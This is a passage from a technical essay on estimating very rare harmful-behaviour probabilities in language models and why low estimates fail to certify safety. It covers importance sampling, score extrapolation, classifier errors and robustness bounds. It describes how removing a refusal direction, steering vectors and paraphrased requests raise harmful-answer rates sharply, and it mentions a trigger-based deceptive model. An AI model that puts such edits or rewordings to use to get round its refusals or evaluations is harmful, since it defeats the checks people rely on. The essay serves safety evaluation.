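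The ideal proposal would be the original model restricted to its harmful answers, each in its original proportion. Every weight would then equal the probability the tester wants, and a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can sample from this ideal, but the cross-entropy method looks for the settings that come closest to it in KL divergence. Angell and colleagues generate answers under randomly chosen settings and then choose the settings φ that minimise

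−(1/k) Σ w(y) C(y) log q_φ(y).

The sum runs over the k answers, C(y) is 1 if the answer y is harmful and 0 otherwise, and w(y) corrects for the settings that produced y. The formula favours settings under which the proposal is also likely to give the original model's most likely harmful answers. Angell and colleagues choose the settings once, on 10% of the requests, and use the resulting proposal for all requests.

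### How far the tests reach

With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples. Across all their tests, Angell and colleagues report that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. On 20 leading questions for each trait, it was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer trait.

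Savings on this scale matter because repeated sampling can change a safety verdict. Revealing Llama-3.1-8B's jump from 1.6% to 74.0% of requests took more than three million answers. Phi-4 went from 1.0% to 27.1%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per request, but less safe after that, and Qwen2.5-7B ended at 63.9%.

The comparison is weakest for the lowest probabilities. Angell and colleagues left out every request with a direct count of zero, because they had nothing to compare the estimate with. By their figures, this excludes about a quarter of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. The lowest remaining counts are also imprecise. One harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

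Yet the method produces much smaller estimates than these. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.4 × 10^-7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 5 × 10^-12 for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. At the Phi-4 rate, one would have to sample about 200 billion answers to expect one harmful answer. Evidence that the method works at 10^-4 therefore doesn't show that it works at 10^-12.

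### How an unbiased estimate can be a thousand times too low

An importance-sampling estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over endless repetitions equals the true probability. A single estimate may still be badly wrong, especially if the behaviour can take more than one form.

For example, one harmful answer that Angell and colleagues reproduce from Llama-3.1-8B first points out that making a fake passport is illegal, and then gives general steps "for educational purposes". A model without its refusal direction might skip the warning and simply answer. Now imagine a behaviour with these two forms and the following made-up probabilities:

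| Form of the behaviour | Probability in the original | Probability in the proposal | Weight of one occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: answers at once | 10^-9 | 0.5 | 2 × 10^-9 |
| B: warns, then answers | 10^-6 | 10^-8 | 100 |

The true probability is the sum of the two, about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from form B. A tester who draws 1,000 answers from the proposal will see form A about 500 times. The chance of seeing form B even once is 1 in 100,000. The estimate will almost certainly be

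500 × (2 × 10^-9) ÷ 1,000 = 10^-9,

which is a thousand times too low. Nothing in the data would warn the tester. Half of the draws show the behaviour, all their weights are equal, and the usual 95% error bar runs from 0.94 to 1.06 in a billion.

The estimator is still unbiased. One run in 100,000 will include a form-B answer, whose weight of 100 raises the estimate to 0.1. Averaging that rare overestimate with the low estimates from the other runs gives the true probability, although no single run's estimate is close to it.

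Importance sampling can certify that a behaviour occurs at some minimum rate, but a low estimate doesn't by itself put an upper limit on the rate. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding 20 times its average. So if importance sampling gives an estimate of 1 in 1,000, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the true probability is at least 1 in 20,000. This holds however poor the proposal distribution is, as long as the classifier produces no false positives.

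Liu and colleagues generate every token with the original model, so they need no proposal. They sort partly written answers into groups and give each group a similar number of continuations. Each answer carries a weight, and they copy or drop answers within a group without changing its total weight. They prove that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping. They can reuse the same samples if the definition of the behaviour changes, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may miss behaviour that fits the new one.

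The estimate can still miss answers of form B if they look harmless until late, because they will then be in a large group of ordinary answers. Reducing that group's share of the samples from 99% to 10% would make form B about ten times less likely to be sampled than under direct sampling. The estimate would again be unbiased only because a rare run that found form B would give it a larger weight.

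### How many samples would be enough

The size of the sample needed depends on how well the proposal covers the behaviour as the original model produces it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number is roughly

exp( KL(p_H ‖ q) ),

where p_H is the original distribution restricted to texts that show the behaviour, and q is the proposal. The result holds when the logarithms of the weights don't vary too widely around their average. With many fewer samples, the estimate will probably be too low.

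In the example, p_H gives form B a share of 99.9% and form A a share of 0.1%. If the weights are equal within each form, the KL divergence is

0.999 × ln(0.999/10^-8) + 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.5) ≈ 18.4 nats,

and exp(18.4) is about 100 million. Direct sampling needs a sample of around one million, so this proposal is a hundred times worse than no proposal at all, even though it shows the behaviour in half its answers. With only 1,000 samples, Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem puts the chance of an estimate of at least half the true value at no more than about 0.5%. The actual chance is 1 in 100,000.

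*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the ratio of the estimate to the true probability to converge to 1. A typical occurrence of the behaviour, drawn from the original model, must have a weight under the proposal that is small compared with the number of samples times the true probability. In the example, a typical occurrence has form B and a weight of 100, so the number of samples must be much larger than 100 ÷ 10^-6, or 100 million.

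Both results depend on p_H, which testers don't know, so they would have to judge from the samples whether they have enough. The usual method is to check that the estimated variance is small, but Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this is unreliable. For any chosen tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably pass this check whatever the problem, even if the problem needs far more samples. In one of their examples, the correct answer is exactly 1, and the estimated error stays fairly small for up to a million samples, so the estimate wrongly appears accurate.

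They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total weight, with 1% as a possible threshold. This works better in their experiments, but they also construct a case where it fails because half of the original's probability lies on one outcome that the proposal almost never draws. The example with two forms would also pass this test, because with about 500 occurrences of equal weight, the largest share is 0.2%.

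Angell and colleagues' selection rule is meant to minimise the KL divergence that sets the required sample size, but it estimates that divergence from harmful answers already found. If none of those answers has form B, form B contributes nothing to the estimate, and the rule does not penalise settings that miss it entirely.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls the problem "under-coverage" and tries to reduce it during training. The method changes the original model's parameters to make the behaviour more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original at each token. Training requires a smooth score that rises as the model gets closer to producing the behaviour, but no examples of the behaviour itself. The method strengthens the penalty when a few samples start to dominate the estimate. This adjustment responds only to the importance weights of outputs that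 have been sampled, so it too would miss form B.

The paper's tests are nevertheless the best evidence that importance sampling can reach very small probabilities in language models. They cover more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10^-9. For events rarer than one in ten million in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 128 samples after training were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average across events. Counting the compute used for training, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for these events. The events, such as the appearance of a particular token, are simpler than harmful advice and offer fewer ways for the proposal to miss something.

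Beh and colleagues' condition also suggests a practical check. If a tester has a real example of the behaviour from the original model, perhaps from an incident report, running that example once through each model gives its weight. A single form-B answer with a weight of 100 would discredit an estimate of 10^-9. The check is impossible when nobody has seen the original model show the behaviour, which is also when a developer would most like to call it absent.

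### What a run without a hit shows

Sometimes even the unsafe version never shows the behaviour. This gives a weaker bound on the probability than a clean run from the original model does, though a developer might take it as stronger evidence because the tester was actively trying to produce the behaviour.

The only general way to get a bound is to make sure that the proposal can't neglect anything the original might write. Suppose that a share α of whole answers comes from the original model and the rest from a steered model with distribution s. For every text y,

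q(y) = α p(y) + (1 − α) s(y) ≥ α p(y).

Adding this up over all texts that show the behaviour gives q_H ≥ α p_H, where q_H and p_H now stand for the behaviour's total probability under the proposal and the original. If n draws contain no occurrence, the rule from clean testing gives q_H ≤ 3/n at 95% confidence. Therefore

p_H ≤ 3/(αn).

With 1,000 draws and α = 0.1, only about 100 draws come from the original, so the ceiling is 3%. It would be 0.3% if all 1,000 came from the original. The steered draws don't lower the ceiling because they might have no chance of showing the behaviour in the form the original would use.

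The same bound applies to a missing form even when another form appears often. In the example, 500 occurrences of form A put no limit on the probability of form B. If 10% of the draws had come from the original, the tester could say only that this probability is at most 3%.

Angell and colleagues mix the models at each token, which gives a much weaker guarantee than mixing whole answers. The proposal's probability for each token is at least α times the original's, so for an answer of T tokens it is at least α^T times the original's. With α = 0.5 and 100 tokens, the ceiling becomes 3/n multiplied by about 10^30, which is too large to rule anything out. Mixing at each token does keep the KL divergence finite, as the method requires, but a divergence of up to 69 nats can still require an impossible number of samples. The ceiling is much lower if the proposal switches back to the original model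 early. If the mixing lasts for only five tokens, the factor is 32, and 1,000 clean draws give a ceiling of about 10%.

A tester who wants a ceiling below 3/n must add an assumption. For instance, if the proposal makes every harmful text at least 1,000 times as likely as the original does, 1,000 clean draws give a ceiling of 3 in a million. This assumption may be reasonable when the tester understands why the original rarely produces the behaviour and has removed the cause. It fails for form B, which the proposal makes 100 times less likely. The lower ceiling is therefore only as reliable as the claim that no form like B exists, which sampling from the proposal can't establish.

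### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A newer method, logit path extrapolation, replaces the weights with a trend line. It also starts with the original model and a less safe version, but it blends their token scores (logits):

blended score = s × original score + (1 − s) × less safe score.

At s = 0 the blend is the less safe model, and at s = 1 it is the original. The tester measures how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of s where compliance is still common. Once the rate is below about 50%, its logarithm tends to fall in a straight line as s rises, so the tester extends the line to s = 1. If the blend complies 10% of the time at s = 0.6 and 1% of the time at s = 0.8, the estimate for the original is 0.1%.

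One test of the method used Qwen 3 4B, with a version lacking the refusal direction as the less safe model. From a standard set of 200 requests, the test kept those that had produced no harmful answer in 100 tries. These were split into requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 tries and requests that produced none. The method distinguished the two groups as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times as many answers, and better than importance sampling.

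The 30-fold saving applies only to ranking requests. The test scored methods by the chance that a request from the riskier group gets a higher estimate than one from the safer group. A method whose estimates were all a thousand times too low would get the same score. It could still help decide which requests to test further, but it couldn't support a claim that a behaviour occurs less than once in a billion answers.

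The straight line was observed in this pair of models, and small samples make its slope uncertain. With 100 answers at each value of s, a rate of 1% means one harmful answer. In the example above, a second harmful answer at s = 0.8 would raise the estimate for the original from 0.1% to 0.4%. The error grows as the line is extended further, and a tester who can't measure rates below 1% has to extend it across seven orders of magnitude to reach 10^-9.

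A larger problem is that the less safe model may fail in different ways from the original. In the two-form example, if we treat each complete answer as a single choice for simplicity, blending scores makes the odds of form A against a harmless answer 10^(−9s). Form A appears in about 11% of answers at s = 0.1 and about 1.6% at s = 0.2, so extending the fitted line gives an estimate close to one in a billion for the original. Form B doesn't become more common than form A until s reaches about 0.72, where each has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. The tester would stop seeing any harmful answers long before that, so the observed rates wouldn't show that the trend was about to change.

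Importance sampling and extrapolation share this weakness when they use the same less safe model, so agreement between them is poor evidence that both are right. Comparing two proposals built in different ways, such as one with a steering vector and one with a fine-tuned model, would be a better check. If their estimates differ by a large factor, at least one proposal is missing something, but they could also agree because both are missing the same thing.

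### Estimates of zero and the cost of guessing low

Importance sampling can also return exactly zero. Beh and colleagues point out that this happens with probability (1 − q_H)^n, the chance that none of the n draws shows the behaviour. If the proposal produces the behaviour once in 1,000 answers on average, a run of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of returning zero. This means the search failed, but in a table of results it could look like the safest possible score.

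Parulekar and Liu examine these failures in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using Wu and Hilton's task of predicting how often a small model ranks one chosen token first. Wu and Hilton's two search methods, ITGIS and MHIS, often found no suitable prompt for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Wu and Hilton compared methods using a penalty that is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b, where the constant b turns zero into a positive number.

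Wu and Hilton chose a, b and c using tokens whose true probabilities they had already measured with billions of samples. Someone testing for a real behaviour can't make this correction, because the true probability is what they are trying to find. Wu and Hilton's ranking therefore reflects how the methods perform with a correction that would be unavailable in practice.

Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that needs no such correction. For a true probability p and an estimate x, it is

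p^(k−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−k) dt, with t running from p to x.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front keeps the penalty for a given relative error about the same whether the true probability is 10^-5 or 10^-9. The exponent k controls how heavily underestimates are penalised. At k = 1.5, the penalty is about 3 for an estimate ten times too low and for one ten times too high. At k = 2, the penalty is almost the same as Wu and Hilton's, and the low estimate is penalised nearly five times as much as the high one. For a true probability of 10^-9 and Parulekar and Liu's choices of ε, the penalty for an estimate of zero is about 30 at k = 1.5 and 3,000 at k = 2.

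They also introduce an estimator, GA-AMLS, that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 lists of activations from ordinary prompts and scores each by how close the chosen token comes to ranking first. It keeps the best 40%, copies them to restore the original number, changes the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the current threshold, and repeats. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.4, so a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds. The table gives the average penalties without any correction from known answers.

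| Method | 1 layer, k = 1.5 | 4 layers, k = 1.5 | 1 layer, k = 2 | 4 layers, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 380 | 312,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 707 | 83,800 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 47 | 8 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 28 | 670 | 4,547 |

MHIS had the lowest error on the four-layer model in Wu and Hilton's comparison, but here it does far worse than the activation-based methods. Most of the difference comes from its estimates of zero, though Parulekar and Liu also fixed a programming error that had worsened QLD's results. Which of the other two methods is better depends on how much underestimates matter. GA-AMLS is usually closer to the truth, while QLD tends to overestimate and so avoids the worst penalties at k = 2. That makes QLD safer for a developer who wants to certify that a behaviour is rare.

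GA-AMLS avoids estimates of zero by assuming a shape for the distribution of activations, including parts of it that no sampled prompt has reached. Parulekar and Liu varied this shape in a test on one difficult set of prompts. With an ordinary bell curve, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low. This fell to 8% with the heavier-tailed curve from their main experiments, and to zero with a still heavier tail. The test covered only 12 tokens, but the size of the effect shows how much a very small estimate can depend on an assumption about unseen data.

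Repeating an estimate doesn't reveal whether it is wrong. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times each on 264 combinations of model, prompts and token, and the five estimates were usually close together even when all were badly wrong. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variation in the errors. A method that makes the same mistake every time will also produce a narrow spread of results. Parulekar and Liu describe GA-AMLS as a way to estimate risk empirically and say that its results are not certified bounds.

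### Errors by the classifier

All these calculations take the classifier's verdicts as correct. If it misses a share m of real occurrences and wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, the rate that a perfect sampling method would measure is

(1 − m)p + f(1 − p).

When the behaviour's true probability p is much smaller than the classifier's false-alarm rate f, the measured rate is close to f and contains almost no information about p. To measure a probability of one in a billion, a tester would need a classifier that makes fewer than one false alarm per billion harmless answers. Confirming this by direct testing would take about three billion harmless answers with no false alarms.

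Importance sampling changes which mistakes matter most. In the two-form example, the proposal gives a harmless answer half the time, each with a weight of about 2. If the classifier wrongly flags one of these answers in a run of 1,000, the error adds about 0.002 to an estimate that would otherwise be one in a billion. The tester can at least find such an error, because a person can read the few flagged answers with the largest weights.

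False alarms probably don't explain the large effect of repeated sampling that Angell and colleagues found. They used a small language model as the judge and counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 0.75 out of 1. After 10,000 answers per request, the judge had flagged at least one answer from Olmo-3-7B for 17.9% of requests. Even if all these flags were mistakes, and every answer was equally likely to be wrongly flagged, the false-alarm rate would be about 1 in 50,000 answers. At that rate, Llama-3.1-8B would also have a flagged answer for 17.9% of requests, but it had one for 74.0%. The judge could be less accurate on Llama's style than on Olmo's, but the difference would have to be large to explain this gap.

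Missed occurrences are harder to find, because nobody has a reason to reread an answer that the judge passed. Missing half of them at random only halves the estimate, but a judge that recognises some forms of the behaviour and never others leaves those others out entirely, just as a proposal that never produced them would. Drawing more samples can't correct this. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that escape detection.

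## Whether a low probability survives a change of prompt or model

Even if a tester has overcome all these problems, and a behaviour really does have a probability of one in a billion, that figure describes one model under one input distribution. Users will send other prompts, and people with access to the weights may steer the model or retrain it. Whether the probability stays small after a small change depends on how one measures the change.

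### What a limit on the change guarantees

Let P be the distribution the tester studied, covering prompts and answers together, and let Q be the distribution after the change. E is the event that the target behaviour occurs. The strictest kind of limit applies to every outcome separately. If no combination of prompt and answer is more than B times as likely under Q as under P, adding up all the combinations that show the behaviour gives

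Q(E) ≤ B × P(E).

The earlier rule covered prompts that become at most R times as common, and this extends it to answers. If B is 148, a probability of one in a billion can rise to at most 148 in a billion.

Such a limit is hard to get for a modified model, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If an edit can double the probability of any token, B is 2 for a one-token answer and about a billion for a 30-token answer. At 30 tokens, the bound for a one-in-a-billion behaviour is about 1, so it rules nothing out.

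KL divergence limits the change only on average, so a few outcomes can become far more likely as long as most barely change. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, give a bound that holds for every positive number c:

Q(E) ≤ [ ln(1 + P(E)(e^c − 1)) + KL(Q‖P) ] / c.

A simpler version, which is my own rearrangement, comes from setting c = ln(1/P(E)). Then e^c equals 1/P(E), the first logarithm becomes ln(2 − P(E)), and this is less than ln 2. So

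Q(E) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln 2) / ln(1/P(E)).

With a KL divergence of 5 nats, a probability of 10^-9 can rise to at most 5.69/20.7, or about 0.27, and a probability of 10^-100 to at most about 0.025. The 0.27 bound is nearly attainable. If Q produces the behaviour in 27% of answers and otherwise keeps the relative probabilities of P, its KL divergence from P is almost exactly 5 nats.

Making the original probability much smaller lowers the ceiling only a little, because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of P(E). To guarantee a rate below one in 1,000 after a change of 5 nats, the developer would need an original probability below about 10^-2,470. Even a tiny KL divergence can allow a large increase in probability. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 57% of the time differ by only 0.01 nats on a single flip. A change of that size can raise a probability of one in a billion to about 8 in 10,000,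 according to Birrell and colleagues' formula with the best choice of c.

### Limits between the average and the worst case

Rényi divergences are a family of measures that give more weight to large ratios than KL divergence does. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) used them to bound the probabilities of rare events when the model of a system may be wrong. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, used them to study how much such probabilities depend on a model's parameters. One member of the family leads to a simple formula. If S is the average of (Q/P)² over outcomes drawn from P, then

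Q(E) ≤ √(P(E) × S).

The table gives my calculations for three kinds of limit, each set at 5 nats.

| Quantity limited to 5 nats | Ceiling for a behaviour at 10^-9 | Ceiling for a behaviour at 10^-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the largest ratio | 1.5 × 10^-7 | 1.5 × 10^-98 |
| Logarithm of the average squared ratio | 3.9 × 10^-4 | 1.2 × 10^-49 |
| Average logarithm of the ratio (KL) | 0.27 | 0.025 |

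Birrell and colleagues also found in their comparisons that KL bounds were tighter for common events and Rényi bounds were tighter for sufficiently rare ones.

The tester has to know S to use the formula, but sampling can miss the outcomes that determine it. Suppose an edit raises a behaviour's probability from one in a billion to one in 1,000 and changes almost nothing else. S is then about 1,000, and the formula gives a correct ceiling of one in 1,000. But a tester who draws 500 answers from the edited model has a 61% chance of seeing no examples of the behaviour. If that happens, every ratio in the sample will be close to 1, so the tester will estimate S at about 1 and the ceiling at 3 in 100,000, which is 30 times too low.

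Birrell and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they used real data on the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries to bound the average failure rate. That rate depends heavily on the few batteries that fail early. The data contained little information about those, so the researchers had to assume how quickly the ratio between the true distribution and their fitted one could grow. Under that assumption, the rate was at most 27% above the fitted value. They describe the assumption as a modelling choice. An engineer may have good reasons for such a choice, but a developer has no comparable basis for assuming how an unknown attacker will change a model.

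### One particular prompt

A user who sends one chosen prompt is making an extreme change to the input distribution. Let P(x) be the probability that the tested source produces prompt x. Sending x every time makes it 1/P(x) times as common, so B is 1/P(x). The following bound is my own application of the ratio rule:

chance that x yields the behaviour ≤ P(E)/P(x).

Suppose the behaviour has an overall probability of one in a billion. If one conversation in 1,000 consists of the word "hello", the probability of the behaviour given that prompt is at most one in a million. A specific question of 20 tokens, each with a one-in-ten chance of following the tokens before it, has a probability of 10^-20. Dividing the behaviour's overall probability by that number gives an upper bound of 100 billion, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

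A low overall probability limits how likely the behaviour is on a particular prompt only if that prompt is more common than the behaviour, and hardly any particular long prompt is that common. For example, the Alignment Research Center describes a deceptive model that is triggered by one known input.

The bound works better for large groups of prompts. If chemistry questions make up 1% of the test source, the behaviour's average probability over chemistry questions is at most 100 times its overall probability. A developer can apply this limit to a customer who will send the same mix of chemistry questions, but not to one who will pick the question most likely to trigger the behaviour.

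At Hilton's talk on low-probability estimation, a listener asked why the probability of a behaviour on an ordinary distribution should be representative of its probability on a more adversarial one. Hilton replied that adversarial training faces the same issue, because testers always have to come up with plausible situations, but wondered whether this was a good answer. I think it is a fair defence of the research, because wide distributions are better than a handful of hand-written prompts. But it doesn't justify a certificate that rests on one estimate, because the behaviour could mathematically have any probability on a prompt chosen by an attacker.

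### A small edit can move the outputs a long way

KL divergence also gives the distance from a model that rarely shows a behaviour to one that always does. Imagine drawing answers from the original model and discarding all that don't show the behaviour. If the behaviour had probability p, each remaining answer becomes 1/p times as likely, so the KL divergence from the original is exactly

ln(1/p).

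A probability of one in a trillion corresponds to 27.6 nats. Forcing the model to write four particular tokens, each of which had a one-in-a-thousand chance, shifts its output distribution by the same amount.

Ordinary instructions can cause changes of similar size. Suppose a model would answer a certain English question in French once in a million times. If adding "answer in French" makes it answer in French every time, the instruction has shifted the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at least 13.8 nats. A KL budget of that size would also let a one-in-a-billion behaviour rise to 70%. A budget large enough to cover everyday instructions therefore guarantees almost nothing.

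The French instruction is three words long and has no obvious connection with weapons or fraud. A developer who asks what an attacker could do needs to know how much effort an attack would take, and distance in outputs is a poor guide to that. Attackers are limited by time, data and computing power, which a distance in nats doesn't measure.

Under the softmax formula, adding a constant b to one token's score multiplies that token's odds by e^b. If the token has a probability of one in a billion, changing that single number by adding 20.7 raises the probability to about 50%. The change could affect much more than one word if the token is the first word of a compliant answer and the model tends to continue as it began.

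Edits to activations can be just as small and simple. The refusal direction is one direction among thousands, and Angell and colleagues computed it for each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, without any training. They kept the candidate whose removal made the model answer harmful requests but hardly changed its token scores on harmless ones. A tester who compared the original and edited models only on harmless requests would have found them very similar.

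An edit can have this effect even when nobody intends it. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) audits the safety of six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Without steering, harmful requests succeeded 4% of the time on Qwen 14B. Steering the model towards a trait called "self-awareness" raised this to 42%, and adding simple attacks on the prompt raised it to 80%. The paper attributes the damage to overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction.

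By my calculation, going from 4% to 42% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.7 nats. A shift of the same size, concentrated entirely on one behaviour, could raise its probability from one in a billion to about 4%. The experiment shows that people who steer a model for a harmless purpose can cause a shift this large by accident. It doesn't show a one-in-a-billion behaviour rising this way, because the behaviour it measured started at 4%.

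*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a similar side effect from vectors built with harmless data. One vector made models more compliant, and another made them answer in JSON, a standard data format. Both made models refuse harmful requests less often, although the JSON vector had a smaller effect. The vectors mainly shifted the first few tokens of the answer away from refusal. If a behaviour depends on how an answer begins, a small shift in those tokens may be enough to change how likely it is.

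To turn a limit on an attacker's effort into a limit on probability, a developer would need a guarantee that no edit the attacker can make changes any answer's probability by more than a factor of B. I know of no such guarantee for a full-size language model.

### Rewording the same request

The single-prompt bound allows a reworded question to have a completely different probability of a harmful answer, but doesn't show that real models behave this way. To test whether they do, Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to reword each of their harmful requests in 25 ways. Grok-3 refused four requests because of biological hazards, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewordings. The instructions asked only for paraphrases, not for wordings that would get round safety training. Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each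 wording.

The table shows two requests that they picked at random.

| Request | Model | Original wording | Highest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10^-12 | 0.0015 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10^-7 | 0.0014 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10^-7 | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10^-7 | 0.28 |
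| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10^-4 | 0.45 |

Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was 300 million times as high for a question about ways to belittle someone over their gender as for the original question. Qwen2.5-7B went from an estimated probability of zero to giving a harmful answer about one time in seven.

These are the highest of 25 estimates, so they don't describe a typical rewording. The highest of several noisy estimates also tends to be too high. To check, Angell and colleagues drew 100 ordinary answers to the original and to the rewording with the highest estimate for 100 of the requests. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Many of the high estimates therefore reflect real differences.

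The low estimates are much less reliable, because they are far below what direct sampling can check and may leave out a form of harmful answer. If Phi-4's true probability under the original wording were one in a million, the rise would be 1,500-fold rather than 300 million-fold, which would still be enough to undermine a certificate. If the lower estimate is zero, the ratio is undefined.

Some rewordings also changed the request slightly. In one example, a user wants to dispute a card payment as the only way to "trick" a shop into giving a refund. The paraphrase drops "trick" and asks for help in proceeding legally. Another replaces spying on people with monitoring them. Angell and colleagues call the paraphrases generally equivalent in meaning, which seems fair for most of their examples, but a model may reasonably be more willing to answer a milder question. That doesn't explain the gender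 examples, because "belittle" and "degrade" are no milder than the original wording.

A developer can respond by certifying a family of wordings instead of a single one, which would at least take riskier rewordings into account. Even if the other 24 rewordings of the gender request never led Phi-4 to give a harmful answer, the average over all 25 would be 6 in 100,000, about 12 million times the estimate for the original wording.

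Angell and colleagues took a step in this direction by using 30% of the rewordings to forecast the rest. If F(t) is the share of test wordings with a probability of t or less, the chance that at least one of n new wordings exceeds t is

1 − F(t)^n.

The forecasts matched the other 70% well. But the split was random, so wordings of the same request presumably ended up in both parts. The result shows that a broad sample of rewordings can predict more rewordings from the same source, but not how well the forecast would hold for people who phrase things differently from Grok-3.

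### How the estimate depends on the source of prompts

Averages over many prompts should be steadier than figures for single prompts, but they still depend on where the prompts come from. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) give clear evidence of this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, using a method called RareTrap. The method needs only a model's answers, so it works on models available to the public only through a company's interface.

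RareTrap first builds an explicit source of prompts. It draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and turns them into 40 points in the embedding space of a "surrogate" model, where each token has a fixed position. It then replaces each point with the nearest token and joins the tokens into a prompt. The surrogate affects only which prompts are likely. The model under test responds to the prompt, and a formula scores how severe the behaviour is.

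RareTrap reaches rare behaviour by selecting the highest scores in repeated rounds, as GA-AMLS does, but it varies the random numbers used to generate the prompts instead of a model's activations. Eshra and colleagues applied it to answers of at least 20,000 tokens and to answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly, both of which waste computing power. RareTrap's average estimates agreed with those from direct sampling in the four configurations where they compared the two.

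The next table gives the probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens for four of the models tested. The columns differ only in the source of the prompts.

| Model | Prompts built from the model's own embeddings | Prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.545 | 0.0093 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.305 | 0.0182 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0191 | 0.0904 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |

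Switching the source lowers the probability by a factor of 59 for Nemotron but raises it almost fivefold for Mistral, so neither source consistently gives the higher probability.

Changing the prompts can also change how models compare. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B had similar probabilities of endless repetition, 5.7% and 5.0%, when Eshra and colleagues built the prompts from Qwen3-0.6B. With prompts from another small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the probabilities were 0.61% and 0.088%, which made Nemotron about seven times as prone to the fault. A buyer comparing the two models could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on which test they saw.

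Even settings with no obvious meaning for users affect the probability. For Qwen3-14B, lengthening the prompts from 20 to 80 surrogate tokens lowered the probability of an overlong answer from 1.0% to 0.086%. Eshra and colleagues regard each probability as a property of the model together with the prompt source, and say that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They recommend using the same source when comparing models.

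The changes here are far smaller than the 300 million-fold rise in the rewording experiment. I think this is because RareTrap averages over a whole source of prompts, so no single wording dominates, and because the behaviours it studied have probabilities between about one in 5,000 and certainty. The probability of a one-in-a-billion behaviour can rise by a much larger factor, and a few prompts may account for every occurrence.

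### Drawing the modification at random

If the prompt source is part of the quantity, a tester can widen the source. The same idea could in principle cover modified models. I propose defining a second distribution, μ, over permitted interventions, such as steering vectors or short fine-tuning runs. The tester would draw an intervention t from μ and a prompt x from the input distribution D, and estimate

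Pr over t ~ μ, x ~ D of [ C(M_t(x)) = 1 ],

where M_t is the model after intervention t. This is still a tail probability, so the existing methods apply. RareTrap's procedure, for example, could move through random steering vectors instead of random prompts.

The usefulness of the estimate depends on the choice of μ. Steering in a random direction, the obvious choice, would be nearly useless. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, a random direction has a chance of about 10^-258 of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the refusal direction. The estimate could therefore be extremely low even though one well-known edit would release the behaviour.

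A better μ would generate vectors with the methods that attackers use. The tester could pick contrasting sets of examples at random, compute the difference between their average activations, and choose the layer and strength at random. If some of the sets contrasted harmful with harmless requests, directions close to the refusal direction would turn up often. The results for "self-awareness" suggest that vectors for unrelated traits would also sometimes work.

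*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) offers a precedent for distributions over weights. It studies how likely random weights are to fall in a region A where networks behave in a particular way, and relates this to the outcome of training:

ln(chance that training ends in A) = ln(volume of A) + ln(average density in A).

The volume is the probability that randomly drawn initial weights lie in A. The density is how many times more likely the weights are to lie in A after training than before.

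The same equation covers fine-tuning by an attacker if we replace the initial weights with random changes to a finished model. Suppose harmful versions of the model have a volume of 10^-258, but the attacker's training favours them by a factor of 10^257. The training will then succeed 10% of the time. The density, here 10^257, corresponds to B in the ratio bound, and a skilled attacker makes it enormous. A tiny volume is therefore reassuring only if something limits how strongly the attacker's training can favour harmful versions.

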